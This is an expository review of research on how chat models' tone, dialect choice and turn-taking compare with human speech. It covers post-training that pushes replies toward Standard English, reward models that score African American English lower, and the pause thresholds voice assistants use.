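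The raters may also have been responding to something other than tone. In one of the published pairs, a user asks how to make code run asynchronously. The rejected answer opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one starts listing ways to do it. In another, the user asks the model's age, and the rejected answer is "i am 30 years old". A rater could dislike the first answer because it is slow to help and the second because it is false. The raters also weren't all users, since GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets.

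Cheng and colleagues also used the PRISM data to check whether the preference varied with race, gender, age or familiarity with chat models, and found no statistically significant differences. This counts against the idea that women as a group want a warmer chatbot. But the overall effect is only 4%, so differences between groups would have to be fairly large to be detected, and the researchers did not compare people by dialect.

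The votes that Çalık and Akkuş collected don't contradict these results, because their voters picked the answer that seemed more human, not the one they would rather receive. A developer who rewards answers for seeming human will get a chattier model than one who rewards the answers people would rather receive.

Cheng and colleagues also used HumT to make a model sound less human, a method they call DumT. They used direct preference optimization to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer had the lower HumT score. The model's average score fell. A control model trained on 500 randomly chosen pairs also scored lower, but the drop was smaller. Its score probably fell because raters already tend to prefer answers with lower HumT scores.

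They then selected 500 prompts on which DumT's answer was noticeably less human-like than the original model's, and had three people judge each pair. DumT's answer won on 40% of the prompts and the original's on 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some judges liked the original for being "personable", and others found it "too friendly". One objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry". Since opinion was divided, either tone would disappoint many people as the default.

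Benchmarks can favor one register without anyone intending it, and a developer who uses such a benchmark to choose between models is partly choosing a tone. RewardBench tests whether a model can tell a better answer from a worse one. In an easy part of its chat section, the original model was right 91% of the time and DumT only 12%. The control model also fell, to 22%, so most of the drop came from training on raters' preferences in general. Cheng and colleagues explain that in the chat section, the answer labeled better often opens with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I can help with that!" In one set of math problems, by contrast, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

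Cheng and colleagues warn that their data is all in English and that GPT-2 reflects American English and the norms of Western, educated and wealthy societies. In another culture, a reserved tone might sound as human as a warm one.

### How models write at length

HumT covers only the first 300 characters of an answer, where a chatbot usually puts its greeting and offer to help. Longer passages look quite different. A team at Carnegie Mellon University led by Alex Reinhart took 12,000 texts by people, including academic articles, blog posts, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text, had the models continue it, and compared the continuations with what the person had written next.

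*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. The second half of "The zipper failed, leaving the boots unusable" is such a clause. The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "failure" from "fail". Both features make prose dense and suit a report better than a chat. GPT-4o also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people. The post-trained models were given 500 words in the right style and explicitly told to match it, so a lack of information about the register can't explain the drift. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, Reinhart contrasts this with people, who adapt their style to the situation.

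In everyday use, a model gets a description of the task rather than 500 words to continue. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven tuned open models under these conditions. They described a situation, such as a conversation between particular people on a particular topic, and had the models write the text. They did this for conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news, and counted Biber's 67 features. They measured the distance between the human and the model texts in each register as

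$$\bar{k}(\text{human}, \text{human}) + \bar{k}(\text{model}, \text{model}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{human}, \text{model})$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between the feature counts of two texts. If the models used these features just as people do, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero.

Two samples of human texts from the same register were at most about 0.0025 apart, and every model's texts were further than that from human texts in every register. Relative to this baseline, the models did much worse on conversation than on how-to articles, and their conversations were less involved than real ones. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

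The models' ranking also changed with the register. Alibaba's Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while the Swiss model Apertus did best in academic writing and how-to articles. A claim that one model is "more human" than another therefore needs to specify the kind of text, and also which people, since the study's conversations came from a British collection.

Models are not limited to one register. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human texts in English and Czech. Most shifted the English texts toward the informational end of Biber's scale, but some reproduced the original style very closely. GPT-4.5 also wrote convincing slang in the Turing test when its prompt asked for it. The models seem able to write informally but tend to return to dense prose when they aren't held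 to another style. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may behave differently.

Post-training is the most likely cause. In Reinhart's study, the base Llama models, which had only been pretrained, used most features at close to human rates, but the tuned versions did not. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) disputes this because it found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence across four pairs of base and tuned models. But divergence rose in three of the four pairs, more than tenfold in one, and four pairs are too few to rule out an effect. The problem does not seem to be shrinking. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with news writers and found less variety of grammar and vocabulary in the tuned models of 2025 than in the older ones.

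People who write with these models take on some of the same register. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and 14% more nouns. Even when the models had to keep edits to a minimum, they removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. If the customer with the sticking zipper asked a model to tidy up her complaint, it might well cut the mention of her sister, who keeps telling her to send the boots back.

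These findings seem to conflict with HumT, which rates chat models' answers as more human-like than web pages. The likely explanation is that a typical answer opens in the register of a friendly clerk and continues in that of a report. A developer who wants the model to sound more human can easily add to the friendly part, but this leaves the rest just as dense.

### The friendly voice before chatbots

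Companies were already prescribing a warm manner to their employees in the 1990s. The linguist Deborah Cameron studied seven British call centers, where staff answered calls about things like phone numbers, car insurance and rail tickets. *Styling the worker* (Cameron, 2000) draws mainly on manuals, checklists and other documents from four of them, so it describes the style managers wanted, not necessarily how staff spoke.

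Some centers scripted every word, while others regulated the manner of speaking, which Cameron calls styling. One item on a checklist was whether the employee had answered the phone "with a smile". The car insurance center told its staff to build rapport, show empathy and use phrases such as "that must have been very distressing for you". At the directory assistance center, employees had to sound as if they had been waiting all day for that particular call, and they were supposed to finish it within 32 seconds.

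Cameron argues that this style closely resembles what people think of as women's language, with its expressive intonation, supportive "I see"s and questions that draw the other person out. Linguists had been studying this idea since the 1970s, and she sums up their findings as showing that some women don't talk this way and some men do. The idea is an unreliable description of women's speech, but it is still a familiar stereotype that companies can use. The materials called the style good service, required it of men too and never described it as feminine, though a manager at another call center told researchers that women were "naturally good at that sort of thing".

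To explain the connection, Cameron draws on the linguist Elinor Ochs, who argued that ways of speaking usually signal gender indirectly, through a quality or role, such as modesty or motherhood, that a culture associates with women or men. Managers who want callers to feel cared for will choose expressions of care, and these sound feminine because people associate caring with women, even if the managers never listened to how women talk. Cameron adds that if men came to do as much of this work as women, people might start to hear the style simply as customer service.

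Chat models are a close parallel. OpenAI's "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default style would have fit easily into one of these call center manuals. In both cases, the people who design the style don't speak it themselves, and a third party enforces it. Some call center workers told Cameron that they put their supervisor's requirements before the customer's because the supervisor's judgment affected them more immediately. Raters have a similar influence on a chat model, regardless of what its later users would have preferred.

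The centers generally didn't regulate accent. A Scottish employee could follow every rule about smiling and empathy and still sound Scottish, although Cameron suspected that managers turned away applicants with very broad accents. An employer can therefore prescribe friendliness without prescribing a dialect, at least when people do the talking, but a chat model has no accent or dialect of its own to keep.

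### From a register to a group of speakers

Cheng and colleagues write that human-like tone in chat models "reflects the language of women and low-status groups". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the femininity score reflects how writers present women's speech. The score depends on the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after "she said", and GPT-2 learned these probabilities from texts whose writers quoted real women or made up fictional ones. "Hello! How can I help you?" scores as feminine and "The Korean War broke out on June 25, 1950" as masculine, although both women and men answer phones and teach history.

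The correlation of 0.47 between femininity and human-like tone is also modest. The two share about 22% of their variation (0.47 squared), so a text can easily score high on one and low on the other. Human-like tone shares much more of its variation with social closeness, about 76%. This fits Ochs's account, in which the developer aims for closeness and the feminine associations follow as a result.

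Analytical language and long words lower the femininity score, and tuned models use plenty of both. If the scores showed whom a model was copying, it would be copying women in its greeting and men in the rest of its answer. It is simpler to suppose that the model learned one register for greeting people and another for explaining things, and that GPT-2 associates each with a gender.

To show that a model copies women's speech, researchers would need recordings of women and men in the same situation, such as answering the same complaints in the same job. They would then need to show that the model's replies are more like the women's, and preferably trace the resemblance to something in its training. None of the studies described here does this. Researchers have also tested how models respond to prompts written in language associated with women, but those tests examine how models treat users,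 not why a model writes the way it does.

The evidence better supports a claim about listeners. The students who checked the femininity score labeled "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as more likely to come from a feminine person. If most users hear it that way, a subservient chatbot could strengthen a stereotype about women even if it didn't copy how women talk. To establish this, researchers would have to measure whether people's beliefs about women change after they use such a chatbot.

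The inference fails more clearly for dialect. The sample answers that Çalık and Akkuş printed were casual but used standard grammar, and a developer could likewise maximize a model's HumT score without the model ever using habitual "be". It is also unclear how HumT would rate the customer's message about the zipper, because Cheng and colleagues did not validate the score on African American English.

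## Dialect: how training settles which English the model answers in

A chat model will almost always use Standard English to answer the customer with the sticking zipper. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for ten varieties of English. They gave it about 50 informal messages in each variety, such as private letters and social media posts, and told it to reply. They picked ten distinctive features of each variety, such as leaving out "a" in Kenyan English ("All I wish you is happy stay"), and counted them in the messages and the replies.

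Replies to messages in Standard American English had 78% as many of these features as the messages did, and replies to Standard British English had 72%. The figure was 10% to 16% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and 2% to 4% for AAE and for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English. Much of what remained was words the model repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish of grilled meat. The model never used a feature of these eight varieties unless the user had used it first.

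The British figure is misleadingly high, because nearly all the British features in the replies are also standard in the United States. Spelling is a better test. Distinctively British spellings appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies, while American spellings rose from 4% of the messages to 33% of the replies. British users were therefore getting American English too, though many may not have noticed because it is so close to their own.

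Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate the replies. The speakers rated replies to the other eight varieties 9% worse for comprehension of the message, 15% more condescending and 25% more demeaning than replies to the two standard varieties. However, each variety had different message sources, subjects and raters, so dialect may not account for the whole gap. When GPT-3.5 was told to imitate the user's style, its replies to the eight varieties were rated 10% more stereotyping and worse for comprehension. GPT-4's imitations were rated better for comprehension but even more stereotyping.

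### Following models through training

To isolate the effect of dialect, Kou and colleagues kept the content the same. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and used rules and word lists to convert each one into six other varieties: British, Australian and Appalachian English, AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian Pidgin. In one AAE version, the user mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks "Do y'all have any tips". The standard version has "keeps" and "you". They also wrote an informal and a formal version of each request in Standard English.

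They gave these requests to ten open models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of post-training, which makes it possible to see when the replies change. Nine of the ten come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, and four of those are different sizes of one model, OLMo-2, so the ten are not very independent.

The main measure is the convergence ratio. For each text, software finds the places where a dialect feature could occur and calculates the share $D$ of places where it does occur. It ignores any part of a reply that repeats the user's own phrases. The ratio is

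$$\frac{D(\text{reply to dialect request}) - D(\text{reply to standard twin})}{D(\text{dialect request}) - D(\text{standard twin})}$$

Suppose the AAE requests use AAE features in 30% of the possible places and their standard twins use them in none. If the model uses them in 4% of places when it replies to AAE and in 1% when it replies to the twins, the ratio is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.30 − 0) = 0.10. The model reproduces a tenth of the difference between the two users. The 1% may be false alarms from the software, so the formula subtracts it. For spelling and some other features, the researchers count occurrences per 100 words instead, because few words in a reply have a separate British spelling.

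The table gives the ratios for OLMo-2-7B. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained for conversation, so the researchers had to present the requests in some format. One was a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, and another was the chat template, the layout that the post-trained versions use.

| Feature of the request | Base model, transcript | Base model, chat template | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
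|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal register | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| AAE | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

It is hard to say how much fine-tuning changed, because the result depends heavily on the format. In the chat template, the base model picked up 41% of the users' informality and lost nearly all of it in fine-tuning, but in the transcript format the base model picked up hardly any. The effect of DPO is easier to judge because the format is the same before and after. DPO reduced the matching of informal register in all ten models and of British spelling in nine. The final round of reinforcement learning changed little.

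Kou and colleagues also compared the first and last versions of models from twelve other families, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The last versions matched the user's informal register less in all twelve families and British spelling less in nine, so the decline is not limited to one institute's methods. Formal register is the exception, as OLMo-2-7B still became more formal when the user did, even after DPO.

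The base model had more AAE to lose than the AAE row suggests. Rules generated the requests for that row, and the model's highest ratio on them was 0.022, when it continued the user's text with no conversation format. It responded more strongly to AAE that people had written. On 225 AAE tweets with Standard English translations, its ratio in the chat template was 0.150 before DPO and 0.009 after. In the transcript format, it again matched almost nothing.

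The measure also covers only a small part of AAE. The software made too many mistakes with several common features, so the AAE ratio is based on only five: "ain't", "y'all", "done" for completed actions, "finna" or "gon" for the future, and multiple negation. It would miss the verb form in "your sister keep telling you", and it doesn't count the habitual "be" in the zipper message. A better detector would be unlikely to overturn the fall to near zero, because the fall is large and consistent with what Fleisig and colleagues found.

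Post-training doesn't remove the ability to write African American English (AAE). When the researchers told OLMo-2-7B that the user was writing in AAE and that it should reply in the same variety, it used AAE features at 0.567 of their rate in authentic texts, compared with 0.009 in its default replies. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style and register had almost no effect on AAE, raising the convergence ratio from 0.001 to 0.003. For British spelling, the ratio rose from 0.058 to 0.104. If the shop wrote "match the customer's style" in its system prompt, the customer with the zipper would probably still get Standard English.

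In October 2026, Kou and colleagues put 100 of the requests to five commercial chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The chatbots matched British spelling at ratios from 0.089 to 0.207 and AAE at no more than 0.009. But they often answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 for GPT-5.3 to 0.502 for Kimi-K2.5. Pidgin has low prestige in attitude surveys, so low prestige alone can't explain why these chatbots avoid AAE. Chatbots generally reply in the language of the message, and they may treat Pidgin as a language in its own right, as many linguists do, but AAE as English. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

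### A preference that the replies conceal

A model that answers everyone in Standard English could still be closer to matching some users than others. To detect this, Kou and colleagues copied a Standard English reply and changed only the dialect features, such as "who keep dragging you" instead of "who keeps dragging you". They then measured how much a training stage changed the probability of the dialect copy relative to the standard reply, first with a request in AAE and then with the same request in Standard English. The matching bonus is the first result minus the second. If DPO makes the dialect copy 10% less likely for the AAE user and only 5% less likely for the standard user, the bonus is negative, meaning that training has discouraged AAE more when the user wrote in it.

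The bonus from DPO for matching AAE was negative in nine of the ten models. For matching British and Australian spelling, nine of the ten had no detectable penalty. After adjusting for each reply's length and how likely it had been before DPO, DPO favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten models. The average advantage was about 2% per token (a word or word fragment), which adds up over a long reply. In 14 further comparisons with models from other developers, 12 also favored British and Australian spelling, and none clearly favored AAE or Singlish.

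The main result is weaker than the count of ten out of ten suggests, because it comes from an analysis the researchers added after running the models. The analysis they had committed to in writing beforehand pointed the same way in nine models, but the effect was distinguishable from zero in only two. Without the adjustment, the result reverses for the largest OLMo-2 model, because its DPO stage raised the probability of unlikely replies in general.

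The varieties in this comparison also differ in more than prestige. Writing "colour" instead of "color" adds one letter, whereas AAE and Singlish involve changes in grammar or extra words, and training might discourage those regardless of their social standing. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that Singlish particles, such as a "lah" at the end of a sentence, are also a matter of vocabulary rather than grammar, yet the bonuses for Singlish and for British spelling had opposite signs in seven of the ten models. This helps only a little, because adding a word is still a bigger change than respelling one. A fairer test would compare AAE grammar with British grammar, such as "the government are discussing it".

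The ordering of the varieties predates post-training, so the model must have acquired it from the text it learned to predict. The researchers had used attitude surveys to rank British English first, Australian second, and the other four varieties together at the bottom. The base version of OLMo-2-7B already matched British and Australian spelling more than that of any of the other four. Post-training then lowered the amount of matching.

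The gap between prestigious and stigmatized forms narrowed during DPO in all ten models, though Kou and colleagues had expected it to widen. It narrowed because the models matched British spelling and informal Standard English less, while their matching of AAE was already so low that it could hardly fall. Kou and colleagues had also expected the models to answer dialect speakers more formally than people who wrote equally informal Standard English, but after DPO the replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal or no different.

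Preference data contains little that could teach a model directly to avoid AAE. The researchers estimate that about 0.12% of opening English messages in a large public log of ChatGPT conversations have one of the AAE features they could check. When a prompt in the preference data for OLMo-2-7B seemed to contain AAE, the preferred and rejected answers had equal amounts of it in 87% of cases. Raters therefore probably rejected few answers in dialect and mostly chose between two standard ones. Training on those choices seems to have strengthened the standard style for everyone.

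### Training a model to match its user

If the scarcity of dialect is the problem, adding some to the preference data should help. Kou and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, with extra pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was in AAE or Singlish and the rejected one was the same answer in Standard English. They had predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of pairs, but adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 had no detectable effect. Adding 60,000, a third of all the training pairs, raised the convergence ratio by 0.043 on average, even for dialect features that the added pairs didn't contain. The increase varied widely across the four training runs, from 0.023 to 0.090.

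The model now used more dialect, but often with the wrong people or in the wrong amount. In one run, it used about one dialect feature per 100 words when replying to people who wrote Standard English. It used up to nine times as much Singlish as Singlish speakers had used, but less than half as much AAE as AAE speakers had used.

The researchers' remedy is a mixture they call calibrated accommodation pairs. In half of the pairs, the user writes in dialect, the preferred answer has roughly as many dialect features as the request, and the rejected answer is standard. Another quarter are the same except that the rejected answer exaggerates the dialect, using it in every sentence. In the remaining quarter, the user writes in Standard English, and the standard answer is preferred to the exaggerated one.

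The table compares this mixture with one-sided pairs, which only reward dialect. The same software built both sets. Except in the Singlish row, the figures are increases over a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Measure on OLMo-2-1B | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio | 0.201 | 0.173 |
| Dialect features per 100 words in replies to Standard English users | 0.378 | 0.001 |
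| Singlish in replies, relative to the user's own | 10.41 times | 0.79 times |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for Standard English | 2.42 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs produced nearly as much matching and almost no dialect for people who hadn't used any, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Removing the pairs for Standard English users from the mixture nearly eliminated the gain in matching. Removing the pairs that penalize exaggeration made the model use far more dialect, even when the user had asked for Standard English. Fine-tuning on the matched answers alone, with no rejected alternatives, had no effect on matching.

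The method is still far from ready for use. Replies to AAE speakers contained only 17% as much AAE as the speakers had written, and a user who asked for an answer in Standard English still got some dialect. The model met two of the five success criteria set in advance. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the calibrated pairs raised the convergence ratio by only 0.017. The method also treats the user's amount of dialect as the right amount for the reply, but in accommodation theory the right amount is whatever the listener wants, which may be none for some speakers.

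### How reward models score dialect

DPO trains the chat model directly on the raters' choices. Using a separate reward model adds another place where a dialect preference can enter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones. They left out the programming questions and used rules to translate the questions and answers in the other 1,843 items into AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for 12 of them.

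In one item, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in Standard English, but favored an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). Training on such scores could make a chat model less careful with AAE speakers, although a 4-point drop means most rankings were unaffected.

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for the same answer in AAE and Standard English. All 17 models scored the Standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. When the question was also in AAE, the gap shrank slightly in most models, but all 17 still scored the Standard English answer higher. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to reply to AAE in Standard English.

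The pattern largely disappears with text that people wrote. Across 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly AAE tweets with Standard English versions by human translators, six reward models scored the Standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. In a second analysis, the team used a classifier to rate how strongly each text resembled AAE. Nine models gave lower scores to texts that resembled AAE more strongly, and eight gave them higher scores.

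Both tests have flaws. The tweets aren't answers to anything, so the reward models had to score them without a question, which they weren't trained to do. The machine translations have the right form, but some of their rules respell words to reflect pronunciation, and one translated answer asks the user to "uploat" test results. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated text produced by these respelling rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may be penalizing what look like typing errors. So there is good evidence that reward models give low scores to this artificial AAE, but much less evidence that they do the same to AAE as people write it.

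Yang also found no stable preference for either dialect. Ten reward models scored the correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in AAE and once with it in Standard English. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the direction depended on the task. On average, answers scored higher when algorithm problems were in Standard English and when logic and planning problems were in AAE. One version of the 8B Llama reward model gave higher scores with Standard English, while another, built on an already instruction-tuned Llama, gave higher scores with AAE. The average differences for each task were small.

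Yang varied only the user's question, whereas Mire and colleagues also varied the answer. The difference matters because a reward model trains a chat model mainly by ranking different answers to the same question. If it takes half a point off every answer to a question in AAE, the ranking stays the same and training has much the same effect. So chat models' habit of answering in Standard English could come from lower scores for AAE answers, but not from lower scores for AAE questions.

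In another test, Yang had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the Standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang takes this as evidence that any penalty for dialect depends on context rather than on individual words. But these words also differ in meaning, and none is a sensible answer to the question. It would be more useful to have AAE speakers write answers to ordinary questions in both varieties, and Mire and colleagues recommend collecting data of this kind.

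### Matching a user's words but not her dialect

Other research seems to contradict this, finding that models adapt to their users more than people do. For *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each new turn with the original speaker's. In 79% of model-dataset combinations, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original speaker had. In 63%, their turns were significantly closer in length to the previous one.

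Some of this apparent matching may come from how it was measured. Base models used words like "some" and "many" less often than people did, so they more often matched a previous speaker who hadn't used any. Still, Blevins and colleagues offer a plausible reason why base models would really match. These models learn from complete documents, many by a single author, so continuing in the same style is usually a good prediction. Instruction-tuned models generally matched less than base models, which fits the decline that Kou and colleagues observed during post-training.

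Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned to real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight languages. The score is the increase in the probability that a reply contains a certain kind of word when the message before it does:

$$P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has it})$$

The adaptation score measures how much more often replies contain a type of word when the message they answer contains it too. If half of all replies contain a word like "not", but 60% do when the user's message has one, the score is 0.10. In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 on function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. Its users averaged 0.035, about as much as people adapt to each other. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages.

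The noun score partly reflects the task, since a reply about boots has to mention boots. But people who answered technical questions in a chat room had a similar task and scored only 0.103. Length may explain some of the remaining difference, because ChatGPT's replies are far longer than chat room messages and give more chances to repeat words. These models are several generations old, and Blevins did not test other companies' chatbots.

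The results are compatible with those of Kou and colleagues because the two measures count different things. Every dialect of English has nouns, pronouns and articles, so a model can match a user's choice of these without leaving Standard English. Repeating the user's nouns also raises the score Blevins uses, while the convergence ratio leaves out phrases copied from the request. For example, a chatbot might tell the customer, "I'm sorry the zipper keeps sticking. Your sister is right that you should send them back." This reply mentions her zipper, her sister and her sister's advice, but uses none of her dialect's grammar.

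Kou and colleagues checked this by applying measures based on function words to the OLMo-2-7B replies from their own study. The scores changed by less than 0.04 between varieties and between training stages, even though the model's matching of British spelling had fallen by two thirds. A developer who tests a model only with such measures could conclude that it adapts well to everyone and miss that it answers AAE speakers in Standard English.

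## Conversational norms: timing, directness and politeness across cultures

Conversational norms are partly independent of grammar. A chatbot could answer the customer with the sticking zipper in flawless African American English and still annoy her by cutting in before she has finished, leaving out what she wanted to know or refusing her too bluntly. Linguists and anthropologists have argued since the 1970s about how much these norms vary, and some of their questions now apply to chatbots.

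### When to speak

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured how quickly people answer yes-no questions in recordings of everyday conversation. The recordings covered ten languages, including English, Danish, Japanese, Lao and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. In all ten, people mostly avoided talking at once and leaving silences. The average gap between question and answer was 0.21 seconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the results. Japanese speakers were the fastest at 0.01 seconds, and Danish speakers the slowest at 0.47. The same things sped up answers in every language. For example, people confirmed something faster than they denied it, and they answered sooner when the questioner was looking at them.

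A gap of 0.2 seconds is too short for someone to notice that the other person has stopped and then think of a reply. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 0.6 seconds. Listeners must therefore predict how a turn will end and start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. Sign language users typically leave the same gap, so this ability doesn't depend on hearing.

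The differences between languages are small, but people notice them. *Whose turn is it anyway?* explains that a "no" tends to come later than a "yes", so listeners may take a delay as a sign of reluctance or refusal. A Dane's ordinary pause could therefore sound like hesitation to someone used to a faster pace. Stivers and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity is why anthropologists have reported dramatic differences where the measurements show slight ones. The long silences reported in Nordic conversation are a well-known example, although *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that these reports lacked systematic measurements.

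Some languages may fall outside the range that Stivers and colleagues found in their ten-language study. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. That is about 50% longer than the longest average in the ten-language study. But the Garrwa figure comes from only 62 questions and a different method, and the paper still broadly agrees that languages differ in degree rather than in kind.

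The situation also affects timing. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* reports that when people arranged trips by phone, the average gap was 0.38 seconds in English, 0.36 in German and 0.39 in Japanese, so the Japanese speakers were no longer the fastest. Timing varies within countries too. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*, a linguist's quick analysis of a large set of American phone calls, found a median gap of 0.03 seconds when two women were talking and 0.13 seconds when two men were. That difference is a third of the spread between the medians of the ten languages. A voice assistant with a single "American" or "Japanese" pace would suit only some speakers and some occasions.

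Two people can also hear the same overlap differently. In *New York Jewish Conversational Style*, Tannen (1981) analyzed two and a half hours of talk at a Thanksgiving dinner in California. Three of the six people there, including Tannen, were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background. They talked fast, left few pauses between turns and often showed interest by speaking while someone else was talking. When Peter, another of the New Yorkers, described how little he was sleeping, Tannen broke in to say that she did that too but found it painful. He agreed and continued his account.

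The same habit worked badly with David, a sign language interpreter from Los Angeles. Tannen asked him a rapid question about how he learned the meaning of signs, and he hesitated. She assumed her question had been unclear and jumped in again to explain, which made him more uncomfortable. The New Yorkers took silence as a lack of rapport, while the other guests took overlap as a lack of attention. One dinner among friends can't show how common either style is. Tannen later told the Jewish Journal that not all Jews talk this way, and that some people who do aren't Jewish.

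In some situations, the norm is silence. *"To Give Up on Words"* (1970) describes several of them, based on the anthropologist Keith Basso's fieldwork among the Western Apache of Cibecue, Arizona. People there kept silent when they met a stranger, in the early stages of courtship, when their children came home from boarding school and around someone who was grieving. Basso argued that in each case people were unsure how they stood with each other, and waited until they could tell. They tended to suspect that a stranger who started chatting right away wanted something from them.

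Basso's account is compatible with the ten-language results, which concern how fast people answer once they are talking. It suggests that a chatbot's cheerful opening question about a stranger's day is friendly only by some people's standards. But it describes one community more than fifty years ago, and Basso objected to explaining the silences by a general Apache reserve, since the same people talked freely on other occasions.

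### How voice assistants handle pauses

People predict when a speaker's turn will end, but many voice assistants wait for a silence of a set length before they reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes this method as the default, and its sample settings use a silence of 0.5 seconds.

Suppose a shop uses that setting on its phone line, and two callers say the same words: "I bought these boots in March, and the zipper, well, it keeps sticking, so I'd like a refund." Each caller pauses three times, the first for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds and the second for 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 seconds. The table shows how many of these pauses the assistant would mistake for the end of the turn.

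| Silence the assistant waits for | First caller | Second caller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 seconds | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant replies after 0.5 seconds of silence, it talks over the second caller before she has asked for anything. Waiting 1.2 seconds avoids interrupting either caller, but both then wait at least that long for every reply. That is about six times the average gap between people, and the first caller may hear it as reluctance.

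Real pauses cause the same problem. In a Turkish study, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), the median pause within a turn was 0.50 seconds, so a 0.5-second setting would treat about half of the pauses as the end. If someone pauses three times in a turn, and each pause independently has a 50% chance of being too long, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

To interrupt at no more than 10% of pauses, the assistant would have to wait 1.38 seconds. Even then, the chance of at least one interruption in the three-pause turn would be $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. In practice, some people would be interrupted more often than others, because someone who takes one long pause will probably take another. They would include people searching for a word in their second language and speakers with dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive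 Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, and it recommends that systems wait longer before deciding that these speakers have finished.

OpenAI also offers a mode that estimates from the caller's words whether she has finished, and waits longer if she trails off. This is closer to what people do, and it should help with obviously incomplete sentences such as "I want to…". But the improvement may be modest. In the Turkish study, a model trained to detect the end of a turn from the text shortened the 1.38-second wait by only about 0.1 seconds.

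Fast talkers have a different problem. *Everything Counts* (2025) explains that an assistant that relies on silence will stop talking when it detects speech, even if the listener only said "uh huh". A caller who talked along to show interest, as Tannen's New Yorkers did, would keep silencing the assistant. Some newer systems can listen while they speak, and developers test whether these can tell a real interruption from a backchannel, a brief signal such as "uh huh" that the listener is following. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), for example, the assistant should keep talking when the caller says "ajá", but stop when the caller asks whether the price includes tolls. Tannen's remark to Peter fits neither category because it was a full sentence but she didn't want him to stop.

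The tests themselves therefore contain conversational norms. According to *TurnBench* (2026), each existing test defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way, without drawing on linguists' analysis of conversation. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) counts any isolated stretch of speech of up to 0.8 seconds as a backchannel, in both English and Japanese, so a one-word "No" would also count.

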